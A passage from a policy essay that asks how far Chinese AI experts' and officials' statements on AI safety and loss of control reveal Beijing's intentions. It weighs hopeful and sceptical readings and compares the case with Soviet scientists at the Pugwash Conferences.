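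Participants' statements have been a much weaker guide to state policy when they proposed restraints on Chinese developers. The theory of cheap talk predicts this pattern, since the modest steps serve both countries and require little sacrifice from either. So although foreigners might treat Xiao's article as a forecast of state policy, they should not treat a signature on the Beijing red lines the same way.

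Cai said China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessments or compliance systems that the United States had designed alone, a condition that may matter in later rounds. She wanted exchanges to be mutual and poorer countries to take part. This is close to the official line, which here makes her statement more useful to an American negotiator, who would learn from it which offer Beijing is likely to refuse.

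A May essay from CICIR, the think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, warned that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises. The essay relied on the International AI Safety Report for its account of the technology, so it adds little to the scientific case. But it is better evidence that people close to the security services take the subject seriously than a warning from Yao would be.

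### The hopeful and the sceptical readings

MIRI gives the most hopeful reading, arguing that China has "consistently signaled a willingness" to work with others on AI governance since at least 2017. Seven of its twelve examples come from officials or official documents, including Xi's 2026 speech and Premier Li Qiang's 2025 call for a global framework. These seven sources are authoritative and consistent over several years, so it is unlikely that a single speechwriter inserted the subject.

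The other five examples are weaker, and they are not independent, since Zeng Yi appears in four of them. MIRI lists his warnings beside Xi's without weighting them differently. It also calls CnAISDA "China's own AI safety institute" and dates its founding to June 2025, four months after its launch in Paris. Even without the experts' statements, there is evidence that Beijing wants to take part in global governance, but most of the official quotations do not address whether it would accept limits on its own developers.

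Sheehan is more cautious. In 2024 he saw "mounting evidence" that China shared the concern about extreme risks, but thought its leaders were at least as worried about falling further behind the United States. He called binding agreements a long shot and hoped for narrow technical cooperation. As a precedent, he cited the Cold War, when the United States shared technology for preventing accidental nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union because it wanted even its enemy to have such safeguards. Such an exchange requires both sides to recognise a common threat. Sheehan thought this was getting closer, and events since then, especially Xi's 2026 speech, fit that view.

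The sceptics doubt that the two sides have the same threat in mind. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Western and Chinese ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally, so a foreigner can think an official agrees with them when the official is talking about political stability. Chan makes a similar argument about the leadership's fears. This objection was strong when the evidence was phrases like "safe and controllable". It is less convincing against a speech that names loss of control, but it still applies to the rules that companies have to obey.

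Sceptics can also explain the friendly official language without assuming any concern about AI. The United States tightened its controls on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen summit. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that China needed to stop the spiral of export controls. In its account of the summit, China promised more cooperation on AI. A government in that position would probably make such a promise even if it had no interest in the subject, so the promise is weak evidence of concern about AI.

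American opposition to global AI rules also lets China call for them with little risk of having to obey them. In Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA. If a future American government offered a binding agreement with inspections, China's response would be much better evidence of its intentions than its current speeches are.

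On present evidence, the participants' statements reflect the Chinese state's intentions on crisis communication and its leaders' growing attention to loss of control of AI. The statements seem a less reliable guide to whether the state would accept binding limits, where experts have been most ambitious and official actions least specific.

### Soviet scientists at the Pugwash Conferences

The Pugwash Conferences, the precedent Guest and colleagues use, give some idea of how such cases can turn out, because historians can now read part of the Soviet record. The meetings began in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The Soviet Academy of Sciences organised the Soviet delegations, and the Party controlled who could travel. The chemist Alexander Topchiev, a senior administrator of the Academy, led the delegations in the early years. In 1961, staff of a US Senate internal security subcommittee published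 a report that treated the conferences largely as an outlet for Soviet propaganda. Critics of the AI dialogues make a similar charge today.

The historian Fabian Lüscher describes the early Soviet participants' overlapping loyalties to the Party and to fellow scientists in *Party, Peers, Publicity*. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which draws on Soviet archives, that contacts of this kind helped change Soviet arms control policy. The two findings are compatible, because officials might listen to a returning delegate whom the Party had trusted enough to send abroad.

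Missile defence is the most useful case to compare with the Chinese one. At a Pugwash meeting in India in 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race. The Soviet participants disagreed, as did their government at the time. Premier Alexei Kosygin still argued for missile defence when he met President Lyndon Johnson in 1967. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting it.

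Evangelista gives Soviet scientists part of the credit, because they came to accept the American argument and took it to their own officials. Cost, the technical weakness of the Soviet system and American plans to build a rival one also favored the change in policy, so nobody can say how much the scientists contributed. But the Soviet delegates' statements in 1964 matched state policy only at the time and did not predict the policy of 1972. What the Soviet scientists heard at the meetings may have mattered more than what they said.

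In 1962 American and Soviet scientists at Pugwash proposed sealed automatic stations that could detect underground nuclear explosions. The idea quickly became official Soviet policy when Nikita Khrushchev accepted a version of it in a letter to President John F. Kennedy that December. But the two governments failed to agree on how many inspections to allow on each other's territory, and the 1963 test ban left out underground tests.

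In 1986 the Soviet Union let American seismologists set up instruments near its main nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Mikhail Gorbachev, arranged the visit. Velikhov was no more independent of the state than Xue Lan is, and he could hardly have obtained permission without his position. Admitting foreign scientists to a secret military area meant giving up some secrecy, and Americans learned more about Soviet intentions from it than from years of statements.

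Even a signed treaty can be an unreliable guide to what a state intends. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons, then secretly expanded its own programme in the following years. The treaty had no system of inspection, so the Soviet Union could make an official commitment without anyone being able to check whether it complied.

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on could provide evidence of intent, as the seismic stations did, though on a smaller scale. If Beijing used it to warn Washington promptly about a dangerous failure in a Chinese model, it would reveal a weakness to its main competitor. A government that only wanted to look responsible would have good reason not to report the failure.
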